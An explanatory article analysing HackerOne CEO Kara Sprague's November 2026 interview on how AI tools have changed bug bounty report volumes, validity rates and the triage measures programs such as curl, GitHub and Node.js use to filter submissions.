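# HackerOne's CEO on how AI is changing bug bounty programs: payouts, report quality and the work humans still do better

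## How bug bounties work and what Kara Sprague said in November 2026

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. These outsiders, who call themselves researchers or ethical hackers, look for the same weaknesses a criminal would, but they have the owner's permission and report what they find instead of exploiting it. They are paid only for results, so a researcher who spends a week on a target and finds nothing earns nothing. A researcher who finds a flaw that somebody else reported a day earlier usually earns nothing either.

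HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other organizations. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in May 2026 that its customers include close to 20 percent of the Fortune 500 (McKinsey, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*). AI has put these programs under strain because it can help researchers find real flaws quickly, but can also quickly write plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Mirko Zorz asked Sprague about both effects in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*, an interview that the security news site Help Net Security published on 3 November 2026.

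### From discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop will refund the same order twice. This is a business logic flaw, because the code runs as written but the rules of the process are wrong. The researcher checks that the refund page is within the program's scope (the systems and kinds of flaw for which the organization accepts reports), then sends in a write-up of the steps that reproduce the double refund and the loss it could cause. The write-up counts as a submission when it arrives and becomes a valid report once someone confirms that the flaw is real and in scope.

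Triage means confirming the reported flaw, rating its severity as low, medium, high or critical, and deciding where the report goes next. An organization can use its own staff for this or buy the service from HackerOne. In HackerOne's service, according to its *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system reviews each report first, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. If it has enough information and confidence, it can close the report or ask the researcher for more detail. Otherwise, the report goes to human analysts with the system's notes. The system can apparently close a weak report before anyone reads it, but it cannot overrule an analyst on validity, severity or bounty.

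An analyst who confirms the flaw writes a summary for the customer and suggests a severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that calculates a score from facts about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account. The analyst also suggests an award from the program's bounty table. Because awards rise with severity, a dispute over the rating is also a dispute over the payment. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, pays $250 in its public program for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one.

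Many submissions are never marked "resolved." A duplicate describes a flaw the organization already knows about. An "informative" report is accurate but calls for no action, a "not applicable" one contains no reproducible flaw, and spam does not describe a legitimate flaw. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds seven points to the researcher's reputation, a "not applicable" report subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten. HackerOne also gives each researcher a score called Signal, based on the quality of their past reports, and lets programs require a minimum Signal before they accept a submission.

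Customers don't usually show how they handle reports, but the software company GitLab publishes its procedure. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's analysts check a report first, and GitLab's engineers usually trust their verdict. A GitLab engineer then works out the CVSS score, opens a confidential ticket for the developers and marks the report as triaged. For medium, high and critical flaws, the researcher gets part of the bounty at that stage. Colleagues must approve the rest by adding thumbs-up emoji, one for a low or medium flaw and two for a high or critical one. GitLab pays the balance when the fix ships, or after 30 days if the award has been approved and the fix is late. It may publish the details 90 days after the patch.

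GitLab has a separate rule for chaining, which means combining several weaknesses into one attack that is more serious than any of them alone. Its engineers score each new weakness individually, then score the whole chain and use that score to set the bounty. A researcher who combines two minor flaws into a serious attack therefore earns more than the flaws would earn separately.

A valid report stays in the backlog until the developers fix the bug. Some organizations pay the researcher when they confirm the bug, and others wait until it is fixed.

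### Who pays, and who may report

The organization that owns the system sets the bounty and pays it, subject to the $50 minimum in HackerOne's *Awarding Bounties*. HackerOne makes its money from contracts with those organizations, and charges extra for triage. AWS Marketplace's *HackerOne* page lists a 12-month platform contract at $500,000, plus a usage charge called a rewards overage fee. But Vendr, which collects data on software purchases, puts the median at $40,000 a year across 280 purchases.

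Every program on HackerOne starts out private. Only invited researchers can see it, and their reports stay confidential. An organization can later make its program public, opening it to everyone registered with HackerOne. This can increase the number of reports five- to tenfold, according to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*. Some organizations run both kinds. GitHub, for example, uses its public program to find people for a better-paid VIP program.

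A vulnerability disclosure program, or VDP, accepts reports without paying for them. It gives outsiders an address to write to, rules on what they may test, and normally a promise not to sue anyone who follows those rules in good faith. In September 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* required civilian federal agencies to publish such a policy but left bounties optional. The agency noted that a financial reward may attract people who would not otherwise look, but may also bring in more low-quality submissions. Bounty programs already had a problem with low-quality reports more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

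The official advice has not changed much since. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, recommends starting with a disclosure policy and considering a bounty later, run in-house or by a contractor. It also recommends opening the policy to everyone. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* is less strict and accepts private disclosure programs for organizations that only want to hear from partners or customers.

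### Sprague's five answers

Sprague began her career at the consultancy McKinsey and then moved to F5, an application delivery and security company. She became HackerOne's CEO on 4 November 2024 (HackerOne, 2024) and had held the job for almost two years when the interview appeared on 3 November 2026. Zorz asked her five questions.

Sprague said people are still better at judging what a flaw means for the organization that has it. AI finds familiar types of bugs in large numbers, but she considers it less reliable when the weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse, an approval they can bypass, or a set of harmless-looking behaviors that together let them take over an account. She would not say how long people will keep this advantage.

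Sprague argued that AI strengthens the crowd model, the practice of paying many independent researchers for results instead of hiring a fixed team of testers, while lowering the value of routine findings. Having many researchers helps because they differ from one another, and models with similar training data may not differ much when pointed at the same targets. She had made the same case in July in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), warning that researchers who all use the same models share the same blind spots. She also told Zorz that payouts were rising.

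Sprague expects routine medium-severity bugs to earn less, while findings that take deeper investigation may hold or gain value. She said organizations have less reason to pay the old price for bugs that have become easy to find. She also said more researchers now race to report these bugs first, which lowers each researcher's chance of being paid even if the advertised bounty stays the same. But she added that easier discovery also helps attackers, which could make it riskier to leave a medium-severity flaw unfixed.

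Sprague said she could not reliably say how much of the AI-generated volume is useful, because nobody can easily tell whether a person, a model or both wrote a report. HackerOne can measure the number of reports and their outcomes, and by her figures submissions have grown faster than valid reports since January 2025. She said that AI makes it easy to produce a convincing-looking report and that checking one can still take considerable time.

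Sprague named business logic as the work hardest to automate, followed by chaining. Chaining is a kind of search, and models are getting better at it. Business logic depends on knowing what a system is supposed to allow. The code may not record why a refund needs approval or who may authorize a payment, so someone has to supply that context. She also listed deciding which findings need attention now as hard to automate. She called her evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive."

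### The report behind the figures

Much of that evidence comes from the tenth edition of HackerOne's annual *Security Research Report* (HackerOne, 2026). The report uses platform data from July 2025 to June 2026, covering 92,194 valid reports, and two surveys from the summer of 2026. One survey covered 408 active HackerOne researchers, and the other covered 111 security leaders at organizations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Germany.

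The platform data are the most reliable part because they record what happened, and they suit questions such as how long a repair took. But they cover only HackerOne's customers, and a rise in valid reports may reflect more programs or wider scopes as much as more flaws. Calculating the validity rate, the share of submissions that turn out to be valid, also requires the total number of submissions.

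The researcher survey needs more care. In it, 72 percent named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68 percent agreed that AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. If the 408 respondents were a random sample, the first figure would have a tolerable margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Selection bias is a bigger concern, because a survey of active researchers leaves out those who used to earn a living from routine bugs, did not succeed at more complex work and gave up. The answers also show where researchers think their opportunities lie but don't test what a model can do in those areas, as Sprague conceded about the 72 percent.

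The survey of security leaders is even less precise, with only 111 respondents. Sprague cited its finding that about 70 percent see validated findings enter the backlog faster than their teams can fix them. That is about 78 people, and the margin of error would be eight or nine points even with ideal sampling. The sample is also far too small to compare countries, and it excludes small companies and volunteer software projects by design. Respondents did not have to be HackerOne customers, which makes the sample less dependent on the company's own clients, but HackerOne cautions that this also means the results are not directly comparable with those of earlier years.

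### Two kinds of "AI report"

Sprague told Zorz that valid AI vulnerability reports had risen 222 percent in two years. The figure counts reports of flaws in AI systems, such as a chatbot that leaks its hidden instructions, whether a person or a model found them. It does not measure how many reports were AI-assisted, meaning that a researcher used a model to find the flaw or write the report. An AI-assisted report may concern software with no AI in it, such as an ordinary web shop.

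The 222 percent increase therefore doesn't measure how many reports machines write. It is partly due to the number of programs with AI systems in scope, which doubled over the same two years. On those numbers, valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by roughly 60 percent per program.

HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* puts a 210 percent jump in "valid AI reports" directly before a passage on researchers who use AI tools, so a hurried reader could mistake the two for one trend. The underlying report, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), attributes 65 percent of that increase to security problems in AI systems, such as prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the text a model reads), and 35 percent to safety problems, such as unethical misuse. Reports submitted by fully autonomous agents were counted separately and were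 far fewer, with just over 560 valid ones, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*.

Press coverage sometimes attributes the flood of reports to AI, as in the headline of CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026), but Sprague said she could not separate AI-made reports from the rest on HackerOne. She told McKinsey that nearly 90 percent of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, so the label "AI-assisted" may no longer distinguish much of the best work from spam.

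### What HackerOne has to sell

HackerOne sells access to researchers, triage, AI validation of reports, automated penetration tests and "red teaming" of AI systems, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. It therefore has something to sell whether customers rely more on people or on AI. On the web page for the 2026 report, HackerOne follows the finding about growing backlogs with a link to its remediation product, the 30 hours that leaders say it takes to validate a critical finding with a link to its AI assistant, and the 222 percent figure with a link to its red-teaming service.

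This matters more for some of Sprague's answers than for others, though it doesn't make her wrong. When she says that AI strengthens the crowd model, or that more of the value now lies in confirming risks and helping teams resolve them, she is describing what HackerOne sells. Her refusal to give a split between human and machine reports is harder to explain as salesmanship, since a confident number would have been better marketing. Her forecast for medium-severity bugs falls in between, because it is bad news for some of the researchers HackerOne depends on but fairly good news for the customers who pay the bounties.

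## How many reports arrive and how many are valid

Sprague's answer about volume is the easiest of her five to check because it includes numbers. She told Help Net Security that submissions have grown 2.8 times and valid reports 1.9 times since January 2025. She didn't give the validity rate or the number of reports, but we can use the two growth figures to calculate by what proportion the rate has fallen.

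If submissions are now 2.8 times their old level and valid reports are 1.9 times theirs, the share of submissions that are valid has fallen to about 68 percent of its old level (1.9/2.8). Submissions rose by 1.8 times the old volume and valid reports by 0.9 times the old number, so the added submissions were valid at half the old rate (0.9/1.8).

The table below starts from 100 submissions in January 2025 and a validity rate of 25 percent. That rate is illustrative, though it matches the one HackerOne gave for March 2026.

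| | January 2025 | Late 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 280 | 180 |
| Valid reports | 25 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Everything else | 75 | 232.5 | 157.5 |
| Validity rate | 25% | 17% | 12.5% |

On these numbers, a triage team used to read four submissions for every valid one and now reads almost six. Of the added submissions, one in eight is valid.

"Everything else" includes accurate reports as well as bad ones. Sprague said most of it consists of duplicates, informative reports, out-of-scope reports and spam. If ten researchers run the same tool on the same code and report the same real flaw, all ten are right, but only the first report counts as valid. The validity rate can therefore fall without reports becoming less accurate. HackerOne hasn't published how much of the remainder is duplicates and how much is spam.

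Some of the remaining reports may also turn out to be valid. Sprague said a growing share of reports is waiting for more information from the researcher or a final decision from the program. These pending reports probably explain some of the fall, but to explain all of it they would have to make up about 32 percent of current submissions, assuming that none were pending in January 2025 and that they prove valid at the old rate.

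### HackerOne's other figures

HackerOne gave a different account in the spring. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (2026), Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne and its chief technology officer, reported 46,947 submissions for March 2026, a record at the time and 76 percent more than a year earlier. He wrote that roughly 25 percent were valid and that this share had held steady as submissions grew. That is about 11,700 valid reports in one month. Of these, 32 percent were rated high or critical, up from the usual 26 to 28 percent.

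Sprague gave McKinsey the same account in May, saying that the share of reports that turn into valid findings had held steady and that the increase was not "AI slop," or careless machine-made text. By November she was saying that valid reports made up a smaller share of submissions.

That same month, Tony Lee, HackerOne's vice president of operations, published an update that was more optimistic about report quality. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that third-quarter volume was 130 percent higher than a year earlier and 22 percent higher than in the second quarter, with October just below September's record. It also describes the signal-to-noise ratio, roughly the balance of useful reports to useless ones, as one that "is improving," but gives no figure and does not state when the improvement began.

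The statements about volume are consistent. If third-quarter volume was 2.3 times that of a year earlier, submissions needed to grow by only about 22 percent between January and the third quarter of 2025 to reach Sprague's figure of 2.8 times. This consistency suggests that her figures came from HackerOne, although she spoke of "bug bounty platforms" without saying whose data she was using.

The statements about validity are harder to reconcile. If Rice was right and the validity rate held through March 2026, submissions and valid reports were both about 1.8 times their level a year earlier. If January 2025 was also much like March 2025, submissions then rose from 1.8 to 2.8 times the starting level, while valid reports rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. Almost all the reports added after March would have been invalid or still undecided.

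Quality may have dropped sharply in late spring and summer, then partly recovered once HackerOne began checking researchers' identities and closing clear-cut reports automatically. In that case, Lee was comparing the autumn with a bad summer, while Sprague was comparing the autumn with January 2025.

Rice and Sprague may also have divided by different totals. If Rice counted only reports that had received a verdict, a growing number of undecided reports would lower Sprague's rate but not Rice's. The undecided reports are probably not waiting for HackerOne's own analysts, since Lee reported that they and their software handled about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier, roughly matching the growth in volume. More of them may be waiting for researchers and customers, as Sprague described. Lee's ratio may also cover only the reports that customers see after filtering, or Sprague's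 figures may cover only paid programs.

HackerOne's annual report counted 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026. At a validity rate of 25 percent, these would have come from about 369,000 submissions, but the growth figures imply a higher total. Rice's numbers imply about 26,700 submissions in March 2025. If volume stayed at that level from July 2025 through January 2026, and February's volume was halfway between January's and March's, Lee's percentages imply about 420,000 submissions for the year and a validity rate of about 22 percent. Any growth in late 2025 would make the rate lower. This rough estimate suggests that validity had started to slip by June 2026. HackerOne could settle the question by publishing monthly submissions with their outcomes.

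### A platform that gives both numbers

*Баги от ума* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, gives figures from Standoff Bug Bounty, a platform run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The platform received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126 percent more than in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700 of them, up 48 percent from 3,200 in the same period of 2025.

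The 2026 acceptance rate is therefore about 26 percent. The 2025 rate has to be estimated, because the article compares nine months of submissions with a full year. Standoff must have received about 8,100 reports in all of 2025. If they arrived evenly, around 6,100 came in the first nine months, and Standoff accepted about 52 percent of those. Even if all the 2025 reports had arrived by September, the rate would have been 39 percent.

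Standoff's decline was therefore probably steeper than the one Sprague described. Only 12 to 15 percent of its additional reports were valid, depending on how the 2025 reports were spread. The table above gives 12.5 percent for HackerOne's additional reports, but that figure depends on the assumed starting rate, so the match may be a coincidence.

Among the reports Standoff accepted, confirmed high and critical flaws rose from 792 to 1,334, or from about 25 to 28 percent of the total, which resembles the shift Rice saw at HackerOne. Ivan Bulavin, product director at Standoff's parent platform, named AI tools as the main reason for the growth. Alexander Kolesov, who heads penetration testing at the Russian company Innostage, told Kommersant that newcomers from other fields now give an AI tool an instruction like "break the site" and bombard platforms with the results. He said many of these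 reports describe vulnerabilities that do not exist.

### The February surge and the "human-only" January

In his timeline for HackerOne, Lee calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era" and dates the start of AI-driven report volume to February. In an earlier post, from May, he attributed the change to more advanced AI models and tools released in February, after which report volume rose by more than 100 percent across the industry.

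Reports also rose on other platforms. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, found that several had identified February, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, as the turning point. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Its rival Immunefi reported a 136 percent rise for the first nine months of the year. These increases are close to HackerOne's 130 percent, so the cause probably lies outside any one company's policies.

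But researchers were already using AI before January 2026, so that month's reports were not "human-only." In October 2025 HackerOne (2025) announced that 70 percent of the researchers it surveyed used AI tools, and called AI-powered testing "the new industry standard." In the HackerOne blog post *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, Williams counted more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous agents in the 2025 reporting period. Nearly half were valid, about twice the rate Rice later gave for the whole platform.

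Similar evidence comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, whose developers received their security reports through HackerOne at the time. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Daniel's week* for 13 December 2025 that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was preparing to announce. In the 27 December issue, he described AI as "almost always used" and complained about a 736-line report. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its security team could handle.

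In February, AI tools seem to have become able to do more of the work by themselves. HackenProof told Ng that Claude Opus 4.6 could work through larger codebases and stay on a task for longer. A researcher who uses AI only to polish write-ups still has to find each flaw, which limits how many reports they can send. They can send many more when the model also does the searching. Lee's label makes more sense as a description of the pace of reports than of who writes them.

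### Why nobody can say how much of the AI volume is useful

To answer Zorz's question about AI-generated reports, HackerOne would have to know which reports AI generated. The text of a report doesn't reliably show how someone found the flaw. One researcher may find a bug by hand and ask a model to write it up in better English. Another may let a model find the bug and then describe it in their own words. Only the first report looks AI-generated, although the model did the harder work of finding the bug in the second case.

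Some people are more confident than Sprague that they can recognize AI-written reports. Williams wrote that reports written entirely by AI tend to be polished but technically shallow, and that triage teams can spot them quickly. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg described two giveaways. One is formatting, such as a capital letter on every word or the same bullet points at the end of every report. The other is an answer far longer than any person would write, which he gets when a reporter pastes his question into a chatbot. But Stenberg warned that bad reports had become harder to recognize because they were now long, detailed and plausible at first reading.

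These signs show only that somebody used AI, and a report that has them may still be correct. They also stop being useful for sorting reports once everyone uses AI. Later in 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in a few months, every one of which involved AI to some extent. That left no purely human reports to compare them with.

Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites and pays bounties for flaws in WordPress software, asks its researchers whether they used AI. In late November 2025, 16 percent of reports came from researchers who said they had, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). By spring 2026, the share was about 66 percent. Wordfence pays the same either way, so it sees no incentive to misreport, although some researchers may still not disclose their AI use because they fear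 a triager will take their report less seriously.

Wordfence's report volume had risen by 453 percent since October 2025. On those figures, even the number of reports with no declared AI use roughly doubled. Either some researchers did not disclose their AI use, or something besides AI also increased the number of reports. Wordfence did not say what share of each group was valid, so Zorz's question can't be answered from its data either.

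### Why public and open-source programs had it worst

The surge was larger in public programs than in private ones, Lee wrote in May, because public programs are open to people who do little more than operate a tool. Programs that cover open-source code had even higher submission rates. Anyone can download that code and scan all of it with AI, without needing an account or touching a live system. Researchers who scan the same repository tend to find the same flaws, so many reports are duplicates. HackerOne says reports of vulnerabilities in source code tripled in a year.

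Open-source projects are also less able to absorb the extra work. Michiel Prins, another HackerOne co-founder, told Computer Weekly that they often have small teams and little to filter submissions before they reach the people who must check them. He said most of HackerOne's customers rely on managed triage so that their own staff see only serious findings. Even Google temporarily stopped accepting reports to its reward program for open-source software in early October 2026. It cited a sharp rise in automated reports, the overwhelming majority of them invalid, according to Коммерсантъ.

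Before February, the increase in reports was less evenly spread across programs. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, and Stenberg published the result in January 2026. Over the previous four quarters, curl's report volume had risen sharply, while volume at programs such as Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of curl's problem but left the exact reason open. The other programs also paid, so money can't be the whole explanation.

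### curl before and after it stopped paying

Stenberg has published curl's numbers for years, so readers can follow one program's validity rate through the whole period. Curl is also a tempting target, since *The pressure* estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment.

curl started its bounty program with HackerOne in April 2019. In the blog archive that opens with *Dropping some TLS laggards* (Stenberg, 2025), he counted 477 reports over the first five and a half years. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, a validity rate of 15.4 percent. In 2025 the rate dropped below 5 percent while the number of reports doubled.

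At curl, the number of real vulnerabilities reported apparently fell along with the rate, which extra junk reports alone would not explain. For every 100 reports in 2024, there were 200 in 2025, but the number of real vulnerabilities among them fell from about 15 to fewer than 10. Stenberg wondered whether researchers had already found the easy ones. He also thought that reports that weren't obvious slop had got worse, presumably because AI had misled the people who wrote them too.

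He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, and moved security reporting to the code-hosting site GitHub. By the time he announced a return to HackerOne, the inflow had "dried out substantially." He returned on 1 March for HackerOne's better tools for handling reports, but did not bring back the rewards.

Report volume then rose again, but this time the reports were better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16 percent of reports were valid, a rate equal to or above that of 2024, and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. *Daniel's week* for 18 April gave curl's rate as one report every 20 hours. Stenberg later put the pace at four to five times that of 2024. Reporters were now finding roughly 60 to 80 real vulnerabilities for every 15 they found in 2024.

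Removing the reward may explain the recovery. Stenberg had stopped paying to discourage people from submitting "made up lies," and people have less reason to send in a guess when it can't earn them money. The quiet February fits this explanation, although the move to GitHub may have contributed. But ending payment does not explain why so many more people then sent good reports for free.

Better models more easily explain why the reports sent to curl improved. When a reader asked what had changed in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." People from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Wireshark, told him they were seeing the same trend. This was an informal poll on social media, but curl's decision to stop paying could hardly have improved the reports sent to those other projects.

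Better models don't explain everything either. In October, researchers had newer models than in March, but Google, which was still offering rewards, said most of the reports it was getting were invalid. The most likely explanation is that better models increased the number of real findings everywhere, while curl avoided many of the speculative reports that rewards attract. The curl data can't prove this, because the bounty ended, the reporting platform changed twice and the new models arrived, all within about a month. Rice cited curl's recovery as an example of what happens when skilled researchers adopt better tools, but did not mention that curl had stopped paying them.

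A validity rate of 15 or 16 percent understates how useful the reports had become. Stenberg noted that a much larger share than before identified real bugs that were not security flaws. These reports lower the validity rate but still give the developers something to fix. He wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI tools are still bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

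The volume of reports had become so tiring that curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and since 26 October it has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In the archive that opens with *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg wrote that he also intends to reject more reports of problems that harm no real user, such as those that depend on combinations of options nobody would use. If he does, curl's validity rate could fall again even if the quality of the reports stays the same.

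## How programs sort useful reports from the rest

A company with a live service to protect can rarely stop accepting reports for a month, as curl did, so most programs filter them. They need to filter because a report now takes far less time to write than to check. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, Sprague wrote that an experienced analyst can need hours to dismiss with confidence a report that was generated in seconds.

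Kakavas (2026), in *Agents vs. agents*, gives a lower figure for the software company Elastic, where a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. The engineer has to read the claim, compare it with the product's intended behavior, rate its severity and often build a test copy of the software to try the attack. Longer reports add to the work. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the average report is three times as long as before and that there are 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023.

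At Elastic's pace, an engineer needs 10 to 20 hours to check 20 reports that someone generated in an afternoon. Without filters, the sender risks very little if all 20 are wrong. Most measures applied before submission make reports harder or riskier to send, while most applied afterwards reduce the work of checking them.

### Identity checks

Since the third quarter of 2026, according to Lee, HackerOne has required researchers to prove their identity before submitting to a bug bounty program. Under HackerOne's *ID Verification*, they photograph a passport or similar document for an outside company, Veriff, and wait up to 72 hours for a result. They must renew the check every year, and each person can verify only one profile. Researchers can still submit to vulnerability disclosure programs, which don't pay, without a check.

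Identity checks make the other limits harder to evade, though they don't measure a researcher's skill. The rival platform Bugcrowd bans accounts that send ten or more invalid reports, but a ban does little to stop someone who can return under another name. Bugcrowd, which announced its own identity checks for May, had seen people rotate through accounts or run several at once to get around its penalties. It had also noticed attempts to use its verdicts as feedback for training AI systems.

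Some honest researchers can't pass the identity check. Anyone under 18 has to ask HackerOne's support staff about alternatives. People whose documents Veriff doesn't support can't verify at all, because HackerOne makes no exceptions and programs can't waive the rule. They can still report to a disclosure program but can't compete for bounties.

### Track records and trial reports

A program can also require a minimum Signal. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines this score as a researcher's average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, excluding reports marked "duplicate" or "informative." A resolved report adds seven points and a "not applicable" one subtracts five, so a researcher with equal numbers of each has a Signal of 1.0. A Signal of 0.0 requires a success rate of about 42 percent.

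Programs can set the minimum Signal score anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, and a researcher's score counts only the past 365 days. In HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, 0.0 is the long-standing default and 1.0 is a good starting point for teams that want fewer reports. Only a minority of active researchers score above 3.0.

HackerOne introduced these thresholds well before the current surge. Its *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* attributes half of all spam and "not applicable" reports to 10 percent of researchers, which is a good reason to judge people by their record. But Signal does little about people whose tools turn up accurate but useless findings, because duplicates and informative reports don't change the score.

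Researchers who don't meet a threshold, including newcomers without a Signal yet, can use trial reports. According to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, each person gets three, shared across all the programs whose thresholds they miss. One confirmed report anywhere on HackerOne restores all three. A duplicate of a valid report restores one if the original was still confidential. A researcher who uses up all three without success must wait 90 days.

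We can estimate how well this rule separates careful researchers from careless ones by ignoring duplicates and assuming that each of a researcher's reports is equally likely to be valid. A researcher whose reports are valid 5 percent of the time has about a 14 percent chance of getting at least one valid report in three. The chance is 58 percent for a researcher with a 25 percent validity rate, the rate HackerOne gave for March 2026, and 88 percent for one with a 50 percent rate. The rule stops most careless researchers, but it also suspends about two in five newcomers whose accuracy matches the March average.

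The 90 days begin when the third report is submitted, however that report is later judged. A newcomer who sends three good reports in a week therefore has to stop until someone confirms one of them. When GitHub (2026) announced a Signal requirement in July, it told newcomers that the requirement wasn't "a wall" and that they could send up to four initial reports, but HackerOne's limit is now three.

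Node.js at first required a HackerOne Signal of 1.0 or higher to submit vulnerability reports, but still let new researchers send a limited number (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). It withdrew that exception on 19 February, so new researchers without a Signal now have to contact the project's security stewards through Slack.

The Signal threshold did not bring the number of reports back to normal. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js, counted 65 reports in March, compared with an average of about 15 a month over two years. There might have been more without the threshold, but most of the 65 presumably came from people with an adequate record. Established researchers use AI too, and the threshold doesn't limit how many reports they send.

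### Proof and fees

GitHub tightened its rules on evidence in May 2026 and now treats a report as incomplete unless it includes a working proof of concept, which carries out the attack and shows what an attacker could gain. It also expects researchers to read its list of ineligible findings, and it closes reports of those findings as "not applicable," which can lower a researcher's Signal. Researchers may use AI, but they must check its output themselves and keep the report short.

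These rules shift work from the analyst to the researcher, and they stop people who paste in a model's output without testing it. They can also exclude researchers who find a real flaw but can't safely prove it, perhaps because the attack would expose customers' data or take down a live service.

Even a working demonstration doesn't prove that the behavior is a flaw. GitHub often receives accurate, well-written reports that some code in a malicious repository, or collection of code files, can run on the computer of a user who downloads it. Git, the underlying tool, allows this by design, and GitHub holds users responsible for deciding whether to trust a repository. An AI model could produce a convincing demonstration of such an attack, but someone who knows GitHub's rules would still have to reject it.

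Node.js now accepts reproducible examples only in JavaScript, a smaller change that saves its volunteers time. Maintainers previously had to translate examples from Python and other languages before they could assess the reports, according to the OpenJS Foundation.

Ng reported that since October, the developers of Firedancer, a program for running part of the Solana cryptocurrency network, have required researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's token, for each report they enter for a bounty. Researchers lose the token even if the report turns out to be a duplicate. This fee deters guessing, because someone who sends 50 reports hoping that one will succeed has to pay 50 times. It also deters people with little money, and people with a real finding who suspect that somebody else has already reported it. A deposit that the program returned for every accurate report would be fairer to them.

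### HackerOne's automated triage

HackerOne's Smart Routing system assigns each new report to an analyst based on the report's severity, the analyst's skills and the researcher's Signal. Lee wrote that historical data help the company tell a trusted researcher from a new account that relies entirely on automated tools. This should get serious reports attention sooner, but a newcomer's report may wait longer than an equally good one from a researcher with a track record.

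AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, handle many of the simpler cases. Between July and September HackerOne gradually let them close more reports that were clearly spam, duplicates, informative or not applicable. Lee put their share at close to 50 percent of total volume.

HackerOne also has a tool, described in its *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, that recommends verdicts but leaves the decision to a person. It can try to reproduce some common attacks in an isolated browser and save screenshots as evidence, but not if the attack requires logging in. For a report that an online shop refunds the same order twice, it would probably return "inconclusive" because the tester would need a customer account.

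Lee says triage throughput in October was about 2.4 times the previous year's, counting reports that move from "new" toward a triaged outcome. If that count includes automatic closures, and if agents handled half the reports this October and none the October before, then people handled about 1.2 times as many as a year earlier, and agents would account for most of the increase.

In October, HackerOne also validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours. It handles the most critical reports first, so this figure is a poor guide to how long medium-severity reports wait. Lee said triage of new reports overall was the fastest in 12 months, but gave no times for lower severities.

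He also wrote that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts. Outsiders can't check this because HackerOne has not published error rates for the agents or the analysts. The most important missing number is how many valid reports the agents close by mistake. If the agents had handled half of March's 46,947 submissions and wrongly closed 1 percent of those, researchers would have lost about 235 valid reports that month unless someone objected.

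A researcher can contest an automatic closure by commenting on the report, which sends it back to a person. The program can also reopen the report. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* limits formal mediation to researchers with a Signal above zero and excludes reports that closed more than three months ago. HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, so newcomers apparently can't use mediation for their first few reports.

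Other companies leave different decisions to software. HackenProof told Ng that AI triages 70 percent of its submissions without human involvement, and that the company wants to raise that to 85 percent by the end of 2026. At the software company Splunk, an AI system posts its verdict to an internal ticket if the evidence is complete; otherwise it stops. People still decide on bounties and talk to researchers.

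### How Elastic checks a report for $2

Elastic, which makes software for searching and analyzing data, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At 30 to 60 minutes each, they would have taken engineers roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. According to Kakavas, the company built its own triage system, which receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation.

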